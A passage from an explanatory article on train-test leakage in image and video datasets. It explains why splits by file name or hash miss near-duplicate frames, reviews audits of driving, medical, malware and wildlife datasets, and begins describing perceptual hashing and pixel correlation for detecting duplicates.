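The experiment used exact copies rather than neighbouring frames, so it does not directly measure the effect of a random frame split. In the first step, if copying a tenth of the test images into training had helped only with those images, and the model had then handled them perfectly, the score would have risen to roughly 0.54. This figure is approximate because mean average precision is not a simple average over images. The score rose to 0.595, so the copies probably also helped with test images that were not in training. If the test images are in video order, about 65% of the uncopied ones had a copied image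 within five frames. Babu and colleagues did not score the uncopied images separately, which would have shown whether the copies helped with them. General familiarity with the two new places may also have raised the score.

Babu and colleagues turned the pattern into a test for existing splits. If adding 10% or 20% of the test images to training hardly improves the score, they suspect that the split was already leaking. They tried this on KITTI, a popular driving dataset, with the first 5,231 of its annotated images for training and the other 2,250 for testing. The score started at 0.852 and never rose by more than 1.2% in one step. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that starts at 0.852 has little room to improve and might have an easy task. A comparison of perceptual hashes gave stronger evidence, finding 851 pairs of training and test images with identical codes.

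The split followed the file numbers, but it worked much like a random one. In one near-identical pair shown in the team's preprint, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), the training image is number 1453 and the test image is number 5442. Frames from one drive must therefore be scattered through the numbering. The preprint concludes that studies using KITTI as a benchmark share a systematic error. That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment did not examine KITTI's official test set, whose annotations are not public.

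Babu, Staron and colleagues (2026) later audited six driving datasets in *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets*. They found 4,513 almost identical pairs in KITTI, affecting 25% of the test images, and 562 in ZOD, affecting 5%. The other four datasets, including Cirrus, had at most three such pairs each. The KITTI count equals the number of pairs with the two smallest hash distances in the earlier study, so both studies probably used the same split by file number.

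## Why does a split by file name or hash miss near-duplicate frames?

Babu and colleagues split KITTI by file number, and frames from the same drive still ended up in both sets. File names and hashes usually fail in the same way, because an identity-based split guarantees only that no value of the chosen key occurs on both sides. If $k(x)$ is the key of item $x$, then

$$k(x) \neq k(y) \quad \text{for every training item } x \text{ and every test item } y$$

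Datta and Miranda Soberanis started with scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* splitter. Its documentation specifies "non-overlapping groups" but gives no guarantee about what the groups contain, and the software doesn't compare images.

When every item has a different key, any split, even a random one, puts each key in only one set. Each frame of a video normally has its own file name, so splitting frames by file name leaks as much as splitting them at random.

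A test is valid only if no test item depends on a training item in a way that the claim excludes. If the claim is about new videos, frames from one clip must not appear in both sets, whatever their names are. Otherwise, as Swelam and colleagues point out, a model can pass the test by recognising the source instead of the class. A split by identity prevents this only if dependent items always share the same key. File names and hashes are poor keys for this purpose because they exist to tell stored items apart.

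### Hashing the name and hashing the contents

Splitting by hash can mean hashing either a file's name or its contents. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, hashed file names to assign 105,829 recordings of single spoken words to training, validation and test sets. A hash function turns each name into a number that looks random but is always the same for that name, and the number determines the set. Warden wanted each file to stay in its set when later releases added more recordings, so that nobody would test an old model on its own training files.

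Hashing file names prevents leakage between releases, but not between neighbouring video frames. The names `frame_0101.png` and `frame_0102.png` hash to unrelated numbers, so the split scatters the frames just as a random draw would. A developer can avoid this by hashing only the part of the name that related files share, such as the number of a plant leaf photographed several times.

Splitting by a hash of each file's contents keeps exact copies on the same side of the split. But NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government standard for secure hashes, states that any change to the data will very probably produce a different hash. People use these hashes to detect tampering, so a tiny edit has to change the hash as thoroughly as a large one. The hashes of two near-duplicate frames therefore give no indication that the frames are similar.

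A dataset can have a hash for every file and still have near-duplicate frames in both the training and test sets. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) describes a collection whose makers hashed every file to detect corruption and duplicates, and split the data by patient where they could. But one of the datasets, TG3K, consists of frames from 16 videos, and its public release supports only a split by frame. The makers give this as the reason a model trained on TG3K alone scores close to the maximum there.

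### One frame and its copies

Suppose a dataset contains frame 101 of a clip, in a file called `clip7_0101.png`. Someone copies the file to a second folder, renames the copy, saves it again with stronger PNG compression and finally converts it to JPEG. PNG compression changes the bytes but preserves every pixel, while JPEG alters many pixels slightly. The dataset also contains frame 102, which the camera recorded a thirtieth of a second later. The table shows which keys match those of the original file:

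| Item | Row number | File name | Hash of bytes | Hash of decoded pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in another folder | Differs | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Renamed copy | Differs | Differs | Matches | Matches |
| Renamed copy, compressed again as PNG | Differs | Differs | Differs | Matches |
| JPEG version | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Next frame | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |

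Splitting by row number only prevents the same row from being used twice, because a row number is just a position in a list. Splitting by file name catches copies that kept their name, provided the software ignores the folder. It can also match unrelated pictures, since the first frame of every clip may be called `frame_0001.png`. These false matches do little harm because they only put unrelated frames in the same set.

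A hash of the bytes finds renamed copies but misses a picture that someone has saved again, or whose stored date has changed. Hashing the decoded pixels catches both, but fails if even one pixel changes by one brightness level. The same limit applies to sound. *Omni-SID* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, notes that hashes of decoded waveforms are poor at catching re-encoded recordings, and adds an approximate fingerprint to catch them.

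None of the four keys connects frame 101 with frame 102. The two files were never copies of each other, so decoding them more carefully wouldn't produce a match.

Exact copies may also be a small part of the overlap in collections of still images. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports 288 groups of exact duplicates containing 626 scans, which could form at most about 1,600 pairs. A similarity search confirmed 5,786 near-duplicate pairs, and 569 of the 1,600 test images had a near-duplicate in the training folder.

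### Malware images with different hashes and identical pixels

A hash can also fail because the developer computed it on the wrong object. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten datasets of images made from computer programs. In most of them, each byte of the program sets the brightness of a pixel. A classifier has to recognise, for example, the program's malware family.

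People who build image datasets from program files usually remove duplicates by hashing the files. But two Android apps may differ only in a signing certificate and a version number, so their files have different hashes even though the code that is turned into an image is the same. In MalNet-Tiny, one of the ten datasets, no file hash occurs twice, yet 14.9% of the test images are pixel-identical to a training image. The duplicate check should have compared the images, since the model is trained on them.

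Comparing exact pixels still misses many near-duplicates. Larson and Leach also computed 64-bit perceptual hashes, treated two images as near-duplicates if their codes differed in at most four positions, and merged overlapping pairs into groups. These are their results for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Split | Test images with an identical image in training | Test images with an identical or near-duplicate image in training |
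|---|---|---|---|
| MalNet-Tiny | Published | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| MaleVis | Published | 5.1% | 50.6% |
| Dumpware10 | Published | 0% | 14.6% |
| AndroDex | Random | 32.3% | 44.3% |
| Malimg | Random | 14.6% | 33% |

Deduplicating AndroDex by file hash or by pixel hash would remove 26.0% of the images in either case, and 12% of the test images would still have a near-duplicate in training.

When Larson and Leach reduced each group of near-duplicates in MalNet-Tiny to one image and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 70.3%. Removing repeated file hashes would not have revealed any of this drop, because the dataset had no repeated hashes. The smaller training set does not seem to be the cause, since accuracy stayed at about 70% when they restored the extra copies of training images, except those that matched a test image.

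On Malimg, accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, which could be chance. Of the two explanations Larson and Leach mention, the better one is that the task is easy. A much simpler model reached 98.4% on Malimg from tiny thumbnails, so the copies could add little accuracy. The other explanation is that their audit found little or no leakage there, but their own count is 33%.

### Photographs from web searches

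Larson and Leach's near-duplicates mostly come from programs that share code, whereas near-duplicates on the web come from people reposting the same photograph. In *Scoring, Not Learning*, Leis and Ma (2026) studied a public archive of 165,769 cheese photographs, built by searching for the names of 1,824 cheeses. After they filtered out pictures of packaging, 62,174 images remained, but these included only 33,583 distinct photographs.

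Leis and Ma first split the images by file name, shuffling the names in each folder and putting 70% in training, 15% in validation and 15% in the test set. This left 60.5% of test images with what they call a "pixel-identical twin" in training. One search often returned the same file under two names, and searches for different cheeses returned the same photograph at two sizes. A network scored 43.8% on the test images with a twin and 28.7% on the others. As with ImageNet's matches in LAION, some of this gap may exist because widely copied pictures are easier to label.

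Leis and Ma then put images in the same group if their byte hashes were equal or if each of two perceptual hashes differed in at most two positions. They checked 400 of the matches that byte hashes had missed. The median pixel correlation between the paired images was 0.9996, so most pairs were evidently the same photograph saved again. After they kept each group on one side of the split, a further search found a near-identical training image for at most 49 of the 5,317 test images.

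### Capsule Vision 2024

The difference between copied files and neighbouring frames is clearest in Capsule Vision 2024, a competition to recognise bleeding, ulcers and other findings in pictures from a swallowed camera. The organisers, Handa, Mahbod and colleagues (2024), report in *Capsule Vision 2024 Challenge* that they combined frames from four sources, cropped and resized them, checked that there were no duplicates, and split them at random into 37,607 training and 16,132 validation images.

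In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) hashed every released image and compared the bytes wherever hashes matched. They found 216 groups of byte-identical files with copies in both the training and validation sets. In 45 of these groups, the copies in the two sets had different names, so a comparison of file names would have missed them.

| Source | Validation images | Groups of identical files in both sets | Missed by a file-name check |
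|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-Capsule | 11,581 | 0 | 0 |
| SEE-AI | 4,289 | 210 | 39 |
| KID | 165 | 0 | 0 |
| AIIMS (a hospital in New Delhi) | 97 | 6 | 6 |

All 41 videos in Kvasir-Capsule have frames in both the training and the validation set, although this table alone could make it look like the cleanest large source. For at least three quarters of the validation frames, the nearest training frame from the same video is at most one frame away. This is about what one would expect from a random 70/30 split of frames.

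The byte-identical groups contain 221 validation images, or 1.4% of the validation set, while Kvasir-Capsule images make up 71.8%. Deleting every file the hash check flagged would therefore leave most of the dependence in place.

The identical files may not raise the score, because the training and validation copies share no label in 177 of the 210 SEE-AI groups. One possible reason is that some frames show two abnormalities and are filed under both, although the organisers meant to exclude such frames.

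After Choi and colleagues sent their results to the organisers, the lead organiser explained that the team had checked for duplicates without hashes, by removing one of two consecutive frames that looked alike. The team had then randomly split the frames in each source's folder for each finding, without grouping them by video. Even a thorough check of this kind would have left the frame after the removed one as a neighbour of the one kept, and the distances show that many directly adjacent frames also remained.

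Neighbouring frames in these videos can differ more than they do in ordinary video. By the organisers' figures, an examination lasts six to eight hours and produces at least 57,000 frames, which is about two per second at the low end. The counts show that the two sets share videos, but not how much this raised anyone's score. Choi and colleagues examined that in separate training experiments. The final ranking used 4,385 other images, only one of which was byte-identical to a file in the public data.

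The file names contained the information needed for a better split. Each Kvasir-Capsule file name begins with a code for its video, and all 41 codes occur in both the training and test sets, although no complete file name appears in both. In *Only Means Only*, Buljić and Muminović (2026) found a similar overlap in a benchmark of recoloured photographs, where only part of each file name identifies the original picture.

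### Why no key computed from single frames is enough

A developer without such codes would have difficulty finding a hash that gives near-duplicates the same value, because similarity is not transitive. In a 300-frame clip, each frame resembles the next, but frames 1 and 300 may look unrelated if the camera has turned a corner.

Equality is transitive. If a key gives every pair of neighbouring frames the same value, then

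$$k(1) = k(2) = \dots = k(300)$$

and frames 1 and 300 have the same value too. If they have different values, the key must change somewhere along the clip, and the two frames on either side of the change are near-duplicates that a split can separate. Every key either gives the whole clip one value or cuts it between two neighbours.

Suppose a clip brightens steadily by half a unit per frame, and the split key is a frame's average brightness rounded to the nearest multiple of five. The clip then falls into about 30 runs of ten frames, each with its own key. In an 80/20 split, a test run from the middle of the clip has a 96% chance of being next to a training run. Only about 16% of test frames are directly adjacent to a training frame, but nearly all are within ten frames of one, or a third of a second. Coarser rounding makes the runs longer, but it also gives the same key to more frames from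 other, similarly bright videos.

Perceptual hashes have the same limitation when software compares them for equality. Choi and colleagues found that only 1,381 of the 11,581 validation frames in Kvasir-Capsule (11.9%) had exactly the same perceptual hash as a training image. When they allowed up to six differing positions in each of two hashes, the number rose to 4,896. But a rule that allows differences no longer works as a key, because one image can be six positions from a second, and the second six from a third, while the first and third are twelve apart.

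Choi and colleagues also measured how the similarity between frames changes with their distance in a video. They used structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. For neighbouring frames whose hashes did not match, the median was 0.647. For frames at least 500 positions apart in the same video, it was 0.432, about the same as the 0.44 for frames from different videos, so this measure does not show that two distant frames come from the same recording.

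Software can instead compare images in pairs, without requiring their keys to match. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) describes a dataset of frames taken every four to ten seconds from videos of sewer pipes. After a random split, its developers compared the perceptual hashes of training and test images and removed the training images that were identical or very similar to a test image. This cut the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922.

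Grouping similar images would avoid discarding so many, but it can also link images of different things. When Leis and Ma allowed the hashes of their cheese photographs to differ in six positions instead of two, chains of similar pairs enlarged the biggest group from 131 images to 617. The pairs added by raising the limit from two positions to four had a median correlation of only 0.63, so many of them were probably different photographs. In video, an abrupt change in the picture can also break the chain, leaving one recording in several groups that a split can still divide between the training and test sets.

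## Does splitting by person, animal, patient or video solve the problem?

Unlike a key computed from single frames, a video number gives every frame of a clip the same value, because it comes from whoever made the recording and not from the pixels. A split by a source key $s$ keeps near-duplicates on one side as long as

$$x \text{ and } y \text{ are near-duplicates} \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) = s(y)$$

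Two frames with the same key may look nothing alike, but keeping them together only makes the training set somewhat less varied. If every pair of near-duplicates shares a key and the keys are correct, holding out whole sources keeps all near-duplicates from being split between the training and test sets, without any need to compare images.

### What a split by source corrects

Medical scans offer the clearest examples. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the brain is a three-dimensional picture, which researchers often cut into flat slices so they can use networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring slices look alike, much as neighbouring video frames do, and every slice is labelled with the patient's diagnosis. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) measured how accuracy changes when slices from the same person are in both the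 training and test sets.

Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*. In the only study that allowed a direct comparison, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% after proper validation, by which they mainly mean splitting the data by patient. The 27 studies that confirmed such a split averaged 78.5% accuracy. The 11 with unclear descriptions averaged 91.3%, and those with a high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. These groups also differ in their patients, scans and diagnostic tasks, so the comparison within one study is better evidence than the averages.

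A failed replication provides similar evidence. Odusami and colleagues had reported accuracies of up to 99.99% for a network that separated stages of Alzheimer's disease on functional MRI scans. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* reports much lower accuracy when the scans were split by person. When 70% of the slices were put in training and 30% in the test set, regardless of whose they were, the median accuracy rose to 84%. Odusami and colleagues may therefore have split by slice, but that can't fully explain their results, because even with this leaky split the replication reached only 79.6% on the comparison for which they had reported 99.99%.

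Readers often can't tell which split a study used. According to the systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, around 31% of studies used slices or patches, and few of those that trained networks on them reported keeping all of a person's data on the same side of the training-test split.

Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, ran the comparison on optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image tissue in very thin slices. In their breast-tissue dataset, consecutive slices are about 18 thousandths of a millimetre apart. They trained the same small network on differently split versions of each dataset:

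| Dataset | Classes | Published split | Random split by image | Split by volume or person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue (AIIMS) | 2 | None | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Retina (Srinivasan) | 3 | None | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Retina (Kermany, version 2) | 4 | 91.1% | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Retina (Kermany, version 3) | 4 | 70.4% | 73.8% | 67.1% |

In the published split of version 2 of the Kermany dataset, one of the most widely used collections of retinal scans, 92% of the test images come from people who also have images in the training set. Version 3 has no such overlap, and the network's accuracy on its published split is 21 points lower. The network scores even higher on the version 2 split than on a random split by image because, according to Tampu and colleagues, some of the test images themselves are also in the training set.

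The size of the effect varies a lot. Tampu and colleagues suggest that leakage raised the breast-tissue score by only four points because the network could already tell cancer from healthy tissue easily. The 30-point drop on the Srinivasan data probably has more than one cause. That dataset covers only 15 people per class, so a test set of 250 images per class uses up three or four people, leaving only 11 or 12 for training. As with the handshape images, splitting by person removes both the near-duplicates and any advantage from having trained on other images of the same person.

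### Missing and broken keys

Developers can only split data by information they have, such as who is in each picture. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (El Mir, 2026) describes networks trained to recognise attributes such as gender using PETA, a collection of 19,000 pictures of about 8,700 pedestrians. PETA records who is in each picture, but its five official partitions ignore this information, and each has more than 1,000 people in both the training and test sets. Accuracy for gender was 90.0% with a random split and 80.9% when El Mir kept each person's pictures in one set. Other researchers' published scores on PETA come from random splits.

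The other collection, PA-100K, has no person identifiers, so nobody can split it by person. El Mir compared embeddings instead and found that only one of the 10,000 test pictures had a similarity above 0.95 with a training picture. This suggests that near-copies are rare, but it is much weaker evidence that few people appear in both sets, because the check would miss a pedestrian filmed from the front in one and from behind in the other. El Mir could have tested how many shared people the check misses by running it on PETA's official partitions, where those people are known.

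Even when a dataset has identity labels, they can be wrong. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, audited MS1MV3, a dataset of 5.2 million face pictures that other researchers had already cleaned. It has 93,431 identity labels, each of which should stand for a different person. Dias and colleagues averaged the embeddings under each label, looked for pairs of labels with similar averages, and kept a pair only if several different pictures under each label matched pictures under the other. They found 1,887 groups of labels that each seem to belong to one person, covering 3,850 labels, or 4% of the total. There may well be more, because the matching requirements were strict.

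Some people in MS1MV3 have two labels. If someone split the dataset by label, with 80% in training, each of these people would have a 32% chance ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$) of having one label in each set. About 600 people would then be in both sets, even though no label would be. Some of their pictures would also be near-duplicates. Dias and colleagues had 4,379,554 pictures left after removing near-duplicates within each label, but 4,357,935 when they first merged labels for the same person, so merging exposed another 21,619 near-duplicates. (Their perceptual-hash limit was fairly loose, so some of these may be different photographs of the same face in the same pose.) MS1MV3 is a training set, and Dias and colleagues did not measure how test scores change when the same person is in both sets under different labels.

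Splitting by video number fails in similar ways. If two people upload the same film, every frame has a near-duplicate under another number. Cutting a long recording into separately numbered clips causes less leakage, at least when the camera moves. If a developer cuts an hour of video into ten-second clips and randomly splits them 80/20 by clip number, nearly every test clip has an adjacent clip in training, but only about 16% of test frames are within one second of a training frame. With a fixed camera, however, even frames in the middle of a test clip share their whole background with the training set.

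### Keys that are too narrow

In the last example the clip numbers are correct, but similar frames can come from different clips, so a split by clip can still separate them. Tampu and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own scans. A split by volume keeps all slices of one three-dimensional scan together, but doctors sometimes scan the same spot several times, and those volumes show almost the same tissue. Only a split by person keeps these repeat scans together.

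Wildlife cameras produce the same pattern. *GorillaWatch* (Schall, Knöfel et al., 2025) describes 738 videos of wild gorillas from a national park in the Republic of Congo. The cameras stood at only 33 places, mostly around trees where gorillas dig for roots, and recorded an average of about 22 videos at each. A group that stays to feed can set off one camera several times in an hour. Splitting by video can then put one recording in the training set and the next in the test set, with the same animals in the same light. *GorillaWatch* therefore groups the videos by encounter, defined as all recordings of a gorilla group at one camera location on one calendar day.

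Splitting by a broader key, such as place instead of video, leaves fewer units to divide. A test set with a fifth of the 738 videos has about 148 videos, but one with a fifth of the places has only six or seven places. The score then depends heavily on which places are in the test set.

### Keys that run across the dependence

Sometimes a broader key would not help, because the items are alike in a way the key does not record. Two people who cross a street together have different person numbers, but crops of them from the same frame share the street, the light and the camera. Whether this matters depends on the label. The street is little help in predicting whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman, but it helps a great deal if the label is a property of the street.

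Splitting by driving sequence can still leak data in online mapping, where a car's computer maps the lanes and crossings around it from sensor data as it drives. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined the datasets that researchers use for this, chiefly nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Their makers designed the official splits for detecting and predicting moving objects, and kept each driving sequence within one set. But different sequences often cover the same roads, so both datasets have considerable geographical overlap between their sets, nuScenes more than Argoverse 2. This is less of a problem for detecting cars, because the traffic will have changed by the next drive, while the lanes will be the same. A network that recognises the place can reproduce the map it memorised in training, and a high score is then weak evidence of how well it would map roads that it has no data on.

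Fixed cameras in the wild raise a similar concern. Schall and colleagues cite earlier work on wildlife videos in which the background alone was a strong predictor. If one group of animals mostly feeds at one camera, splitting by animal leaves the link between that camera's background and feeding in both the training and test sets.

Forensic camera identification means working out which camera took a picture from the traces left by its sensor and software. Every camera has to appear in both the training and test sets, so the data should be split by scene instead. Hadwiger and Riess (2020), in *The Forchheim Image Database for Camera Identification in the Wild*, point out that in VISION, an older benchmark, pictures from the same camera sometimes show closely related scenes. A network can then recognise the scene and infer the camera. For their own database, they photographed 143 scenes with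 27 phones and put 97 scenes in the training set, 18 in validation and 28 in the test set. Nearly every phone recorded every scene, so a network can't identify the phone from the scene alone.

Experiments on attention decoding show that shared content does not always inflate a score. In this task, a listener hears two people talking at once, and a model predicts from the listener's brain signals which speaker the listener is following. Alavi and Williamson (2026) found in *CoupleFlow* that most of the task's public datasets use the same stories for every listener, so holding out listeners or trials leaves the same speech in the training and test sets. The datasets had no reliable story identifiers, and one numbers its files separately for each listener. Alavi and Williamson compared that dataset's audio and found that its 1,401 trials contain only four different pieces of content.

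They then retrained four models on two datasets, once with shared stories and once without. Sharing stories changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.0 percentage points. Alavi and Williamson attribute these small changes to the models having no way to memorise a story and attach an answer to it. Even the 2.0-point gain may partly reflect more varied training data, because that model learned from all four pairs of stories in the dataset instead of three.

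Splitting within a trial was far worse. When windows from the same trial were in both sets, two older decoders scored 16.7 to 31.5 points higher than when whole trials were held out. As with the watermelon recordings, a model can identify which stretch a window comes from and infer the label from that. One decoder reached 86.0% this way on a dataset whose brain signals, as far as Alavi and Williamson could establish, do not line up with the audio. Keeping each trial entirely in one set therefore matters most here. Knowing only that two sets share stories is not enough to conclude that the score is badly inflated.

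Some claims require holding out two keys at once, such as new listeners who hear new stories. If every listener hears every story, and the developer reserves a fifth of each for testing, then

$$\underbrace{0.8 \times 0.8}_{\text{training}} = 64\%, \qquad \underbrace{0.2 \times 0.2}_{\text{test}} = 4\%$$

of the recordings are usable. The other 32% combine a training listener with a test story or the reverse, and have to be left out of that round. Alavi and Williamson ran such a test, and the accuracy of their own decoder on one dataset fell from 72.7% for known listeners to 68.0% for new ones. Another dataset had to be excluded altogether. Its makers had paired the podcasts differently for different listeners, so chains of shared podcasts connected all its trials, and no division of the trials could separate the content.

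### When every identity must be on both sides

Re-identification means recognising an individual from earlier pictures of that individual. The model compares a new picture, the query, with a gallery of labelled pictures and picks the individual whose pictures are most similar. It can only recognise a known individual if the gallery contains that individual, so the split has to put some of each individual's pictures on each side. A careless split can put two neighbouring frames on opposite sides.

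*Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in PIPA, a benchmark of photos from private albums. PIPA's original split often puts one of several photos taken in a row in the gallery and the next among the queries, which makes the task so easy that comparing raw pixels works. The paper introduces three alternative splits, which divide each person's photos by album, by date, or by visible evidence of a different day, such as another season, hairstyle or set of clothes. However, albums do not always correspond to single events, and many dates are missing or wrong. The split by day required people to inspect the photos, and only 199 of the 581 people in the test data had enough suitable photos to be included.

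The largest effort of this kind concerns animals. Adam, Čermák and colleagues (2024), in *WildlifeReID-10k*, combined 37 datasets into one benchmark with 140,488 images of 10,772 animals, from sea turtles and whales to cows. Almost none of the source datasets had a usable split. As far as Adam and colleagues know, all but one either came without a split or had a random one, although many contain bursts of photographs from one sighting or frames from one video. They first thinned the most repetitive sources, keeping for example every hundredth frame of a polar-bear dataset that would otherwise have contributed 140,000 images of 13 bears. They then split the images in three steps:

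1. They set aside about 5% of the animals in each dataset, 523 in all, and put all their images in the test set. These animals test whether a model notices that an individual is new.
2. For most datasets with dates, they chose a cut-off date for each remaining animal. Roughly the oldest 85% of its observations went into training and the later ones into the test set. This is the time-aware split.
3. For the other datasets, they estimated which images came from the same sighting. They computed embeddings with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and linked two images of the same animal if their similarity exceeded a threshold. Images connected by a chain of links formed a cluster. All clusters went into training, and the test images came from those that had no link to any other. This is the similarity-aware split.

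To check the clusters, Adam and colleagues applied the method to datasets that do have dates, choosing thresholds by eye for each one. The method attached 8,206 of 45,637 images to others, and only 464 of those were grouped with images from a different date. Of the clusters with two images, 97.5% came from a single time, as did 77.4% of those with six or more. The clusters therefore rarely mix sightings, but the check did not measure how many images from the same sighting the method failed to link, and those images can still leak between training and test sets.

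Adam and colleagues then compared both splits with random splits that had the same number of training and test images for each animal. They used MiewID, an existing network for recognising animals. The first row below gives its accuracy on known animals, averaged so that each animal counts equally within its dataset. The second row combines this accuracy with how well the network recognises that an animal is new.

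| Test | Datasets with dates: random split | Time-aware split | Datasets without dates: random split | Similarity-aware split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known animals | 81.5% | 69.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Known and new animals | 72.6% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 63.6% |

The time-aware split lowered the score for known animals by 12.3 points, and the similarity-aware split lowered it by only 1.5. (The paper's text gives 12.3 as the drop on the combined test, but its table shows 16.7 for that test.) The datasets without dates may contain fewer photographs from the same sighting, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, since several of them consist of video frames. The similarity-aware split probably removes only the closest copies and leaves other pictures from the same sighting split between the training and test sets. The time-aware split may also lower the score for a reason unrelated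 to leakage, because animals grow, moult and acquire scars. Applying the similarity-aware split to the datasets with dates would help to separate these explanations, but Adam and colleagues do not report that test.

They also did not retrain MiewID for each split. Its developers had already trained it on much of the same data, so the absolute scores are probably too high in every column. Only the gallery changed between columns. The 12.3-point drop therefore measures how much it helps to have a picture from the same sighting available for comparison, not how much it helps to have trained on one.

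*GorillaWatch* deals with training and comparison separately. Schall and colleagues divided their 135 gorillas into 75 for training, 17 for validation, 16 for testing and 27 that were recorded in only one encounter. No gorilla is used for both training and testing, so the network can't have memorised a test gorilla. To keep near-duplicates out of the comparison, they apply a cross-encounter rule. For each query, the software temporarily removes every image from the same encounter from the gallery, then looks at the five closest images that remain. The 27 gorillas with a single encounter can't serve as queries, since the rule would leave no picture of them to find, but they stay in the gallery as possible wrong answers.

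Schall and colleagues considered putting early recordings in the gallery and using later ones as queries, but decided against it because sightings are irregular and few queries would have had a correct match. Under the cross-encounter rule, every image of a test gorilla can be a query once and part of the gallery the rest of the time. However, if a gorilla returns to the same tree the next day, that counts as a new encounter, so the gallery will contain the animal in front of the same background. Cropping the pictures to the face or body removes most of the background, and Schall and colleagues also computed which pixels the network relied on, to check that it was using facial features.

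*ApexID* (2026) also uses this approach. It combines 19 animal datasets, sorts 132,533 images into 96,435 observation groups, and keeps each group on one side of the split. It validates its models both on new sightings of known animals and on animals held out of training entirely.

### When the split is stricter than the task

The strictest split available, with new people at new sites on new days, would prevent most leakage, but the score could underestimate how well the model will work in actual use. Adam and colleagues raise this problem for their clusters. If the threshold is too loose, a cluster will include pictures from different sightings that look alike because they show the same animal. Moving all of them into training removes the ordinary, recognisable views from the test and makes the task artificially hard. Even with a good threshold, their rule that only unlinked images can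 enter the test set may make the task somewhat too hard, since a picture that resembles no other picture of the animal is likely to show an unusual pose or angle.

PIPA's split by day selects for people whose appearance has changed, which makes it a good test of whether a model can recognise someone years later. The task is easier for an app that sorts holiday photographs. The user labels a few pictures from the beach, and the app has to find the same people in the same clothes in the others. The original split, with its photos taken in a row, is closer to that use.

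The same reasoning applies to places. A farmer who installs fixed cameras in one barn wants to know how well a model will recognise the same cows in that barn next month. Holding out the barn would instead test how well the model works in a new barn. Overlap between training and test roads is harder to defend this way in online mapping, because a company whose cars only drive on roads it has already mapped could store the map and would have little need for a network that redraws it.

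No unit of splitting is right for every task, as the UCR archive's opposite rules for recognising classes and recognising subjects show. When people will use a model in more than one way, the best solution is to report more than one score, as Adam and colleagues do for known and new animals.

### Matching the unit to the claim

The unit to hold out follows from the claim, together with anything the items share that could give away the label:

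| What the score should show | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| How well a model labels the remaining frames of partly labelled clips | Single frames, in the proportion that annotators will leave unlabelled |
| How well it recognises known people or animals on another occasion | Whole sessions, days or encounters, with the later ones in the test set where there are enough |
| How well it works for new people, patients or animals | Everything from each individual, after merging labels that belong to the same one |
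| How well it works at new hospitals, farms or camera sites | Whole sites, along with any other recordings of the individuals seen there |
| How well it maps roads on which it has no data | Whole areas, far enough apart that no stretch of road is visible from both sides |
| How well it identifies a known camera from pictures of new scenes | Whole scenes, for all cameras at once |
| How well it works for new listeners who hear new stories | Listeners and stories together, leaving out recordings that mix the two |

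## How can near-duplicates be found and kept on one side of the split?

Splitting by person, day or place works only if someone recorded those things, and many image collections lack such records. Developers then have to compare the images. They choose a measure of how alike two images are, treat pairs beyond some threshold as near-duplicates, join the pairs into groups, and assign each group to one side of the split.

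### Difference hashes

The difference hash, or dHash, is a perceptual hash that records where a picture gets brighter from left to right. Software converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to nine pixels wide and eight high. In each row, it compares each pixel with the one to its right and writes 1 if the right one is brighter and 0 otherwise. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the eight rows give 64 bits. The number of positions at which two hashes differ is their Hamming distance.

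The table shows how this works for one row of a shrunken picture, with invented brightness values.

| Version | Brightness of the nine pixels | Bits | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 52, 60, 61, 75, 90, 88, 70, 72 | 11111001 | 0 |
| Brightened by 20 | 60, 72, 80, 81, 95, 110, 108, 90, 92 | 11111001 | 0 |
| Next video frame | 41, 52, 61, 60, 74, 90, 87, 71, 70 | 11011000 | 2 |
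| Mirror image | 72, 70, 88, 90, 75, 61, 60, 52, 40 | 01100000 | 4 |

Brightening the picture leaves every comparison unchanged. Resizing and recompression also change few bits, because shrinking the picture removes most of the detail they affect. In the next frame, the two bits that flip come from neighbouring pixels that were almost equally bright. Mirroring changes half the bits, as many as expected between unrelated pictures. Cropping or rotating can do the same, because it moves the content within the grid.

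The hash is least reliable for pictures with large flat areas. In a nearly black frame, most neighbouring pixels are equal and give 0, so night-time frames from two different cameras can have the same code. Overexposed frames have the same problem.

### Comparing pixels

Pixel correlation compares two images of the same size pixel by pixel. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the brightness values at position $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two averages, then

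$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

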